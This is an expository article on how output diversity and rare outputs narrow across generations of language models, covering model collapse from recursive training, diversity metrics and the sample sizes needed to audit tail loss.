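# Tracking Output Diversity and Rare Outputs Across Generations of an AI Model

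## Model lineages and how their output can narrow

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Most models do this one token at a time, as Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, explains. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

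p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The software produces text by drawing one token at a time, adding each to the context before drawing the next. The same question can therefore get different answers. The range of answers depends on the whole distribution, which nobody can inspect directly because there are far too many possible texts, so an auditor sees only samples. If an answer appears in none of 500 samples, its probability may be zero, but it may also be one in a thousand, because an answer that rare is missing from 500 samples about 61% of the time.

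Developers often retrain and replace their models. A lineage is a sequence of models from one developer in which each release succeeds or builds on an earlier one, and each release is a generation. Narrowing is a fall in the range of outputs along a lineage, whatever the cause. It matters most in the tail, meaning the outputs that are individually rare under a stated reference distribution. A reference distribution is a fixed set of answers or texts, with their frequencies, used as the standard of comparison.

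### What changes between two releases

A developer first creates a base model by pretraining it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To make a new generation, the developer may pretrain a new model from scratch on newer data or continue training an existing model on additional text.

Post-training follows, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Preference optimisation, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the answers that raters preferred more likely and the alternatives less likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The provider's serving settings also shape what users see. These include hidden instructions, output filters and the sampling temperature (which controls how often less likely tokens come up), and the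 provider can change them without retraining the model. A new version number may reflect a change in any or all of these steps.

Two models can lose diversity at different stages of the same post-training process. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and RL. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct lost most of its diversity during DPO. RL raised the diversity of Think's output on most tasks, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, because the reward concentrated probability on the dominant correct strategy. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned model, so "building on an earlier model" can also mean branching off partway through another model's post-training.

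### How training on model output removes rare outcomes

Training on text that earlier models wrote is the cause of narrowing with the most theory behind it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) calls this process model collapse and distinguishes two phases. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

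They traced the process to errors that compound over generations. The main one is sampling error, because any training set is finite and some rare outcomes don't appear in it. Limited capacity also contributes. A model that cannot represent the true distribution will distort it even with unlimited data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The learning process adds further error through biases in gradient descent and the choice of training objective.

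Sampling error alone can remove rare answers from a model's output. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1%, and the next model learns only from 1,000 texts drawn from the current one. On average, one of those texts will contain the answer, but the chance that none do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none do and the next model reproduces the frequencies in those texts, the answer's probability falls to zero, and no later sample can contain it. An answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from only about one in 23,000 samples of that size.

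An answer that survives the first draw usually appears only once or twice in the sample, so the next draw is about as likely to lose it. The answer is gone from roughly 73% of lineages after five rounds and roughly 84% after ten. Its mean probability across many parallel lineages stays at 0.1%, because the few lineages that keep the answer come to produce it too often. A larger sample shifts the risk to rarer answers. With 10,000 texts per round, the 0.1% answer is nearly safe in any one draw, but an answer with a probability of 0.01% is lost 37% of the time.

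If the loop continues for long enough, only a single answer remains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, showed that in this simple model the expected number of generations before this total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (the spread) of the starting distribution. With web-scale data that means trillions of generations, so the concern for a real lineage is the loss of rare outcomes.

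The example also assumes that the next model has no other source of data, starts with no knowledge and cannot produce anything absent from its sample. Real language models break the last two assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, the damage was minor. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model considered likely, but also some text that it would never have produced. A collapsing model can thus lose genuine rare outputs and gain spurious ones, and a simple count of unusual outputs would not separate the two. The team generated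 text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of rare outputs because it looks for high-probability continuations and so trims the tail before sampling error has any effect.

### When the loss stops

How much of the tail survives depends on what else enters the training data. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained lineages of simple word-count models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks at the start, and followed the words outside the 1,000 most frequent. After twelve generations the results were these:

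| Training data in each generation | Share of rare words left in the training text | Growth in perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 0.86 | 1.3 times |
| All earlier data kept | 1.00 | 1.3 times |

Random sampling of word frequencies, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the rare-word share to within 0.03 when the training text was model output alone or model output mixed with fresh text. The worked example is therefore a fair account of models of this kind. But OPT-125m kept 0.59 of the rare words after ten generations on its own output, where sampling alone predicted 0.33. Every generation in that test restarted from the same pretrained weights, which remained a source of rare words because the loop never changed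 them. Neither restarting nor carrying weights forward protects everything. In a further test on recent research abstracts, lineages that carried their weights forward predicted rare words worse than lineages that restarted. With made-up facts that never changed, however, the lineages that carried their weights forward retained far more.

Selecting which samples to keep can undo the protection. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, the surviving share of rare words fell to 0.05, compared with 0.57 for a random half. Developers commonly filter synthetic data for quality, and filtering that favors typical text removes rare outputs faster than random selection does.

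The early experiments mostly replaced each generation's data with the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which synthetic text is added to the original data. They pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error rose over the generations under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. They also proved that for linear regression, the error has a fixed upper bound if data accumulate but grows with every round if data are replaced. Accumulation is also closer to practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, because earlier data stay on the internet after a model is trained.

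However, a bound on average error does not guarantee that rare outputs survive. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The perfect score in the last row of the table is nearly automatic, because Le's measure counts words in the training text, which still includes the original text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructed cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Synthetic data is not harmful in itself. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model that learns only from another model's output stays stable if that other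 model draws on stable sources.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint later published in *Physical Review Letters* (2026), shows how little outside data it takes to stop total collapse in exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that a few averages determine completely. In each round, the researchers drew M samples from the current model, added m samples from an outside source and refitted the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. With m = 0, each average takes random steps with no preferred direction until it reaches a value where it can no longer move, and most of the variety is gone. With m = 1, the model can instead settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation around the outside source, however large M is.

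King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes this as prevention "in all cases", but the preprint states that whether and how much outside data help depends on the model and the source, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. The rule also requires one real data point in every round. Even then, it recovers very little of the tail. In the worked example, one human text per generation would bring back the lost 0.1% answer once in a thousand generations on average. Borkar's *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion through a more general proof. A closed loop ends in a single outcome, while any continuing outside source, however small, keeps the long-run average correct but leaves individual generations noisier than the source.

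### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Some of the disagreement in this literature is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In three, collapse means that the average error on real data rises at all, jumps catastrophically, or grows without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, distinct clusters vanish or merge, the tail disappears, or the model starts to produce things that the real distribution does not contain. The eighth is a change in scaling, where extra data improve the model less than they used to.

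The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment on synthetic faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because they defined collapse as any rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who defined it as unlimited growth in error, took the same curve as evidence that collapse had not occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error under realistic conditions, but they do expect models to lose some real tail data. They leave open how much and how fast.

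Defining "collapse" and "policy narrowing" by cause is more practical for an audit. Collapse is then narrowing caused by training on the output of earlier models. Policy narrowing is narrowing that a developer chose, for example by training a model to decline certain questions or standardise its answers.

### Why lost range matters

Alignment research asks whether AI systems do what people want, including people whose views, languages or problems are rare in the data. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that small languages, dialects and the viewpoints of marginalised groups often already sit in the low-probability region that recursive training erodes first. They warn that a model could become narrow while still writing fluently. Their argument rests on theory and small experiments, not measurements of commercial lineages. If they are right, ordinary benchmarks would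 be a poor way to detect the problem. When questions in a rare language make up 0.1% of a test, a model that fails all of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points. Benchmarks can also miss the loss of unusual but correct answers. After SFT, the Think model solved 92% of the GSM8K problems but retained only 36% of its base model's diversity on them. The score alone shows neither this drop in diversity nor whether the missing variety consisted of mistakes or valid alternative solutions.

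An audit therefore has to establish whether range fell between two generations, by how much, and why. Samples can show whether it fell, within the limits of their number. Measuring the size of the fall requires a scale finer than "present or absent". *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), for instance, forecasts the chance that a rare group's share of the output drops below a set fraction of its original share, and allows for a later recovery. The cause is hardest to establish, because an RL stage that rewards one method, a decision to standardise answers and a training set full of model-written text can all lead to fewer distinct answers to the same question.

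## Measures of diversity and what each one misses

To measure how much a model's output diversity has fallen, an auditor must first decide when two outputs count as different. They may use different words, lie far apart in a numerical representation of meaning, or belong to different classes of answer. An output can also differ from the outputs of other models. Each criterion has its own family of measures, and different families can give conflicting results for the same outputs.

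Measures of diversity also depend on which outputs are compared. Per-input diversity is the variety among several answers to one prompt. Across-input diversity is the variety among single answers to many prompts. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) chose across-input diversity in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* to describe a model's language in general. A model that gives every prompt its own fixed answer has high across-input diversity but no per-input diversity, so an audit of rare answers needs repeated samples from the same prompt.

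### Words and phrases

The simplest word-level measure is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Distinct-2, the number of different adjacent word pairs divided by the total number of pairs, can score a paraphrase higher than a new idea. The answers "time is a river" and "time is a thief" make different comparisons but score 0.67, because only four of their six word pairs are different. "Time is a river" and "hours flow like water" score 1.0, although both compare time to flowing water.

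Length distorts the score as well. Long texts repeat common words, so distinct-n falls when answers get longer, even if the model's vocabulary hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues deal with this by drawing 40,000 n-grams at random from every model's output. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead uses expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce:

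EAD-n = number of different n-grams ÷ [V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^G)]

Here G is the total number of n-grams and V is the number of possible n-grams, which is the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10,000 random draws would produce about 9,060 different tokens, so the adjustment raises the score by about 10%. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so the adjustment has almost no effect on the score for pairs. Real word frequencies are also far less even than in random draws, so using equal sample sizes is safer than relying on the adjustment.

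Compression ratio is another word-level measure. The auditor joins all the outputs into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The ratio reflects long stock phrases that counts of single words would miss, but it has the same weakness with paraphrases. Gzip also looks back only 32 kilobytes for repeats, so the order of the responses can change the result.

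Neither measure separates good variety from bad. Guo and colleagues point out that a model with random, untrained weights would produce very varied strings of tokens. Word-level scores therefore mean little unless the text is of reasonable quality.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings usually point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated texts. The mean cosine distance of n outputs is the average of 1 minus this similarity over all pairs:

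mean cosine distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Some authors, Guo and colleagues among them, halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1. Rao's quadratic entropy is almost the same quantity, but the average includes each output's zero distance from itself:

Q = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

For vectors of length 1, Q equals the total variance of the embeddings, and the mean cosine similarity in a set of n responses is 1 − Q × n/(n − 1). Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured an average Q of 0.191 in sets of 50 responses, equivalent to a mean similarity of 0.805.

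Both quantities describe how tightly the outputs cluster. Effective rank describes how many directions they spread in. The auditor finds the variance of the embeddings along each principal direction (the eigenvalues λᵢ of their covariance matrix), converts these to shares pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if it is spread equally over d directions. The Vendi Score applies the same formula to a matrix of similarities between outputs. It is one of four measures that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports side by side. Another variant, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ² and gives less weight to minor directions.

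Measures of tightness and of the number of directions can give opposite results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics. Time was the least diverse topic by Q within each model, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most responses stayed close to one idea, and their small deviations from it pointed in many directions. Effective rank doesn't depend on the overall size of those deviations, because the shares pᵢ would stay the same if every response moved halfway towards the average. An auditor who relied on it alone could miss that a lineage's answers were becoming more alike.

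A wider spread of embeddings doesn't guarantee more ideas either. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the average effective rank within a model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The researchers then had another language model sort a sample of responses by core idea, and found that the effective number of ideas had risen only from 3.34 to 3.99, which is within the range of chance. However, this count included only ideas with at least ten responses. The share of responses that fitted none of these ideas roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%, and may include new but rare ideas.

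When each prompt has only one output, some of the spread in the outputs comes from differences between the prompts. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, remove that part. They compute the matrix version of entropy for prompts and outputs together, subtract the entropy of the prompts alone and take the exponential, which gives an effective number of outputs beyond what the prompts explain. For short continuations of training texts by OLMo, a family of open models, this number was 297 with plain sampling, 12% below the 339 for the training data. On the same texts, distinct-2 was 0.558, 21% below the training data's 0.709. Both measures were lower for the model, but by different amounts, so a statement such as "diversity fell by 20%" is meaningful only if it names the measure.

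### Counting classes of answer

The third family of measures first sorts outputs into classes, such as "oak" and "maple" for trees, or one class for each distinct claim about a topic. Let pᵢ be the share of outputs in class i. Richness is the number of classes, and Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, explain why they use neither richness nor entropy on its own. Richness gives a class with one member as much weight as a class with thousands. Entropy accounts for each class's share, but its scale is awkward. Halving the number of equally common answers always lowers entropy by one bit, so when a model goes from 1,024 such answers to 512, its entropy falls from 10 bits to 9, which looks like a 10% decline even though half the answers are gone.

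Hill numbers, which come from ecology, solve the scale problem. In Wright and colleagues' notation,

D = (Σ pᵢ × (1/pᵢ)^ℓ)^(1/ℓ)

The parameter ℓ sets the weight of rare classes. At ℓ = 1, D is richness. As ℓ approaches 0, D approaches exp(H), known as Hill-Shannon diversity. At ℓ = −1, D is 1/Σpᵢ², which depends mostly on the common classes. All of these are effective numbers, so a value of 5 means as much diversity as five equally common answers, and halving the number of equally common answers halves the score.

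Suppose model A gives one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% each, while model B splits evenly between two answers. Model C gives one answer 87% of the time and thirteen others 1% each.

| Model | Richness | exp(H) | 1/Σpᵢ² | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 91% |
| B | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| C | 14 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 87% |

For A, the entropy is 0.91 × ln(1/0.91) + 9 × 0.01 × ln(100) = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500, and exp(0.500) is 1.65. A has higher richness than B, 10 compared with 2, but B has the higher exponential of entropy. However, exp(H) is nearly the same for B and C, although a user of C gets the same answer 87% of the time. The modal share, the fraction taken by the most common answer, distinguishes B from C but does not measure how the remaining answers are distributed.

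Hill-Shannon diversity can also stay almost level while the tail disappears. If a model has 100 answers at 0.99% each and ten rare ones at 0.1% each, exp(H) is 103.4. If the next generation loses all ten rare answers, exp(H) falls by only 3%, to 100.

### Sorting free text into claims

One-word answers sort themselves into classes, but paragraphs don't. Wright and colleagues wanted to know how many different pieces of information people would get if they asked a model about the same topic in different ways. Their procedure has four steps:

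1. The model answers 200 prompts about the topic, built from templates that the researchers took from real user chats.
2. A language model splits each response into separate claims, three sentences at a time.
3. For each claim, an embedding model finds the six most similar earlier claims, and a second model judges whether the new claim and each of these imply one another. The claim joins the class of its best two-way match, or starts a new class if it has none. A further pass breaks up classes that have grown too large.
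4. The researchers compute Hill-Shannon diversity from the class sizes, after reducing all models' samples to equal coverage, the share of the distribution's probability that the sample has already reached.

They applied this to 27 models and 155 topics, which produced about 70 million claims.

Step 3 tests for mutual implication because cosine similarity alone would merge claims that disagree. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it had a similarity of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory", which makes the claim false, still gave 0.805. Any threshold loose enough to group ordinary paraphrases could put such sentences in one class and understate diversity.

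The stricter test, which groups claims only when each implies the other, more often makes the opposite mistake of separating claims that belong together. Its classes scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, against 3.48 for classes formed by similarity alone. But in about 14% of checks, a claim left on its own belonged in an existing class, compared with 0.4% for the similarity method. A missed match looks like a rare claim, so these errors inflate the tail of the distribution, which is the part a tail audit is meant to measure. Differences between generations are safer to interpret than absolute values, provided the error rate stays the same.

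Researchers can also ask a language model to group outputs directly. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that conventional metrics don't reliably capture whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem use different approaches, and had a language model group solutions by method instead. Its groupings agreed with human reference labels 85% of the time, slightly more than human annotators agreed with one another (80%). Grouping by method is much closer than word overlap to what researchers want to measure in mathematics, where a reward may concentrate a model on one correct strategy.

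The choice of family matters more when an auditor compares individual outputs than when they compare averages. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), measures based on n-grams, embeddings and a judge model largely agreed about which of five generation methods produced more diverse output. They agreed less about individual outputs, and the judge and the n-gram measures agreed least. Averages over a whole model generation are therefore more reliable than a list of outputs that a single measure flags as unusual.

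### Surprisal of one-word answers

Very short answers need neither an embedding model nor a judge. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and ran each prompt eight times per model. The score, answer-choice surprisal, measures how unlikely a model's answers are among the answers of all the other models:

s(a) = −log₂[(count(a) + 1) / (F + V)]

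Here count(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, F is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers, including the scored model's own. Adding 1 keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's score is the average surprisal over all its answers, and each additional bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models.

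Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, of which 790 were oak, and the answers included 12 different trees. A model that always answers oak scores −log₂(791/844), or 0.09 bits. If a model gives a thirteenth tree, that answer scores −log₂(1/845), or 9.7 bits. A model that answers oak seven times and the new tree once averages 1.3 bits per answer.

Parikh chose this design after a pilot with free-form answers gave a misleading result. A measure of embedding dispersion ranked Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but the distance came from its long answers and formatting. When limited to one word, the model scored 1.38 bits, compared with a range of 1.00 to 5.30 across all models, and every answer it gave was also given by some other model. If a developer changes the usual length or layout of answers between two releases, the measure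 could falsely indicate a change in content.

Surprisal measures how far a model's answers are from those of other models, not how varied they are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs and mango as a fruit in all eight. These answers raise its surprisal but show no variety. Parikh therefore also reports self-distinctness, the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. The two measures correlate at 0.85 across the panel, because a model that samples more widely gives unlikely answers more often. Scoring only each model's most frequent answer reduces this dependence but does not remove it. A model's surprisal can also change because the other models changed, so comparing generations requires a fixed set of comparison models.

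The one-word format also has drawbacks. When Parikh dropped the length instruction, the most common answers mostly stayed the same. Oak, for example, led in both formats, with 94% of one-word answers and 95% of free ones. The models' rankings changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two formats. One-word answers also can't show a loss of variety in tone, reasoning or the structure of an argument.

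### Diversity within models, between models and in the pool

A diversity score for pooled outputs can hide whether the variety lies within each model or between models. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with two forests that contain the same 50 species in the same numbers. In one, every small plot has all 50 species, while in the other, each plot has a single species that differs from plot to plot. Any diversity measure computed on the whole forest gives the same result for both. The first forest corresponds to models that each produce varied outputs but are interchangeable, and the second to models whose outputs are each repetitive but differ from model to model.

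Rao's Q separates the two sources exactly when every model contributes the same number of responses:

Q(pooled) = Q(within models) + Q(between models)

The within term is the average Q of the individual models, and the between term is the variance of the models' average embeddings. For the metaphors, Q was 0.341 in the pool and 0.191 within models, which leaves 0.150 between models, or 44% of the total. Effective rank and participation ratio don't split into a sum as simply, so an auditor has to calculate them separately at each level.

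In an audit of one lineage, the generations take the place of the plots. If each release always gives one answer but that answer changes with every release, the pooled outputs look varied even though a user of the current release gets no variety. Narrowing shows up in the within-model figure, tracked from one generation to the next. The between-model figure shows how far a release's typical answers have moved.

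### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Scores on all these measures need something to be compared with, and this has caused problems for the best-known claim about narrow output. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models repeat both themselves and one another. In its leading example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed "just two primary clusters": time as a river and time as a weaver. Across a broader set of open-ended prompts, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to different prompts had pairwise similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

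Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any writer would beat this baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, whether or not they share an idea. The researchers proposed a stricter null distribution (the range of values expected without the claimed effect), made up of pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They built it in two ways from 43 models' responses, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts gave a median similarity of 0.72 between different ideas, and having a language model label the ideas for 15 prompts gave 0.70.

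| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses say the same thing. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, cosine similarity ranks the first pair higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The original pairs still pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. The new null also consists of model output, so the comparison would not detect any style shared by models that makes different ideas look alike. Only human answers to the same prompts could show how much of the similarity is specific to models. The researchers tried to collect some,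 but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

A second statistic in the original work has a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 for each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models. If each model's responses were completely separate from the others', all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote a response, 50 random draws would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has worked out what number a set of truly diverse models would produce.

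The reanalysis undermines the threshold more than the measurement, since its own responses, mostly from newer models, also had an average similarity of about 0.8. Comparisons between generations of a model are affected even less. If two generations answer the same prompts and their responses go through the same embedding model, both have the same floor, meaning the similarity score that different ideas get anyway, so a rise from one generation to the next still needs explaining. The raw score can understate that rise, however. If the floor is near 0.70, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 is only about 6% in the raw score, but the excess over the floor grows by half, from 0.10 to 0.15.

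### Concentration and tail in the time metaphors

Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis did not support the two clusters, for reasons that apply to any single-number measure of diversity. They ran three clustering algorithms on 2,150 time metaphors from the original study and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters, so the number of clusters depends too heavily on the algorithm to serve as a measure. They then had a language model record what each response compared time to, both in that set and in 750 new responses from 15 models.

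In the new set, 80.5% of responses used a river as a metaphor. A sculptor was second at 18.4%, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 responses listed several metaphors. If each metaphor is counted separately, rivers make up 49.1% of the 1,229 total, and the effective number of metaphors is 6.23.

| Set of responses | Share that use a river | Effective number of comparisons |
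|---|---|---|
| New set, all 750 | 80.5% | 6.23 |
| New set, the 617 with a single metaphor | 85.1% | 1.86 |
| Original authors' set, all 2,150 | 90.2% | 7.11 |

Four in five responses contain the river, but an effective number of 6.23 could be read as a fairly even choice among six images. The river share alone would leave out the 36 other images that appeared at least once. The two measures also rank the diversity of the two full sets in opposite order, because the original set has both the higher river share and the higher effective number. Most of that effective number comes from one model that answers with long brainstorming lists. Without that model's 50 responses, it drops from 7.11 to 2.05.

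An auditor who wants to describe both the dominant answer and the tail has to report at least the modal share and an effective number. The auditor must also count replies that list several options the same way for every generation. Otherwise, a release that starts offering several options per reply could more than triple its effective number even though its first choice hasn't changed.

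## Measuring the tail: rare outputs and sample size

A modal share and an effective number describe the shape of a model's output, but they do not show which rare answers are still in it. To find out, an auditor must first choose a reference distribution, because an answer is only rare relative to one. The auditor can measure the human tail (outputs that are rare in a body of human answers), the inherited tail (outputs that were rare under an earlier generation), or the current tail (outputs that are rare under the model being audited).

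Suppose people who are asked to name a musical instrument give nine common answers 10% of the time each and ten rare answers 1% of the time each. Generation 1 of the model gives the nine common answers as often as people do, but only four of the ten rare ones. It replaces the other six with answers that no person gave, such as misspellings and invented instruments. Generation 2 keeps those six and replaces the remaining four rare human answers with four more that no person gave.

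| | People | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Share of output in the current tail | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Human tail kept | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Generation 1's tail kept | – | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Generation 2's tail is as long as the human one, but it contains no outputs that people produce. Shumailov and colleagues' retrained models showed a milder form of this, as they lost genuine rare outputs and gained spurious ones.

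The inherited tail shows what the latest release changed, but not what was lost before the baseline. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If every release keeps 90% of its predecessor's tail, each audit against the predecessor shows a 10% loss, but after seven releases only 48% of the original tail is left. The current tail is useful for estimating how much a sample has missed, but it cannot show loss. Measuring tail loss therefore requires a human reference or, if none is available, one early generation used as the baseline for every audit.

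### Why averages hide tail loss

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. If the model makes 1% of tokens ten times less likely, the average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, and perplexity rises by only 2.3%. The increase disappears if each of the other tokens becomes about 2.4% more likely.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems*, looked for this pattern in a training loop. Zhang trained a language model with about 30 million parameters on short children's stories for 15 generations, raising the share of model-written text in steps from zero to 100% at generation 4. At each generation, Zhang measured perplexity on validation data and the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts.

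Perplexity improved from 68.0 at the start to 37.9 at generation 3 and stayed near that level at generation 4. Over the same period, entropy fell from 4.52 to 2.19. Perplexity rose sharply only after that, reaching about ten million by generation 14, when entropy was down to 0.32. Five runs with different random seeds showed the same sequence.

Some of the early fall in entropy is harmless, because a model that predicts better is also more certain. In a well-calibrated model, average entropy equals the logarithm of perplexity, so the improvement in perplexity would account for a fall from about 4.2 to 3.6. If Zhang's entropies use the same natural-log units, most of the drop came from overconfidence. This check is rough because the prompts and the validation stories are different texts.

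The experiment is good evidence that perplexity can look healthy while a model's predictions narrow, but weaker evidence about how soon this would happen in a commercial lineage. Zhang generated the training text at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which trimmed the tail much faster than sampling error would. Zhang also tested capping the model-written share at half, starting at generation 4. Perplexity ended at 13.7, but the model's internal representations began to freeze at about the same generation as without the cap, and Zhang concludes that hidden narrowing persists even without a visible failure. However, the freezing began at generation 2.6 on average, so the cap came too late to delay it.

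Entropy is also an average, and it does not show which outputs disappeared. Zhang's more direct evidence on the tail comes from an image classifier trained on its own sharpened labels for 25 generations. The share of weakly supported classes that it still gave a meaningful probability fell to 0.15. Accuracy also fell, from a peak of 37.4% to 25.7%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown the problem by the end.

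Counting how often a rare class appears can also be misleading. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* describes an experiment in which an image generator was retrained for six rounds on T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare class at 20%. The training data included slightly perturbed copies of the generator's own images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had pushed some T-shirts across the boundary into the bag class and moved typical bags towards the edge of it. Similarly, a language model could keep answering in a dialect 1% of the time while using fewer and fewer of the dialect's own words.

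### How many samples a rare output needs

If an output has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% output, this chance reaches 95% at n = 299. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/p samples. By the same rule, if an answer is absent from 300 samples, the auditor can rule out a share above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a share of 0.5%.

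That calculation applies to one output chosen in advance. If twenty outputs each have a 1% chance of appearing in a sample, 300 samples will miss one of them on average, and the chance of seeing all twenty is only about 36%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 samples.

Detecting a decline takes many more samples than detecting presence. To compare a share p₁ in one generation with p₂ in the next, the usual approximation for the number of samples from each is

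n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 samples per generation. With that many samples, the auditor would expect about 47 occurrences before the fall and 23 or 24 after it.

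| Original share | Samples to see it once (95% chance) | Samples per generation to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 430 |
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
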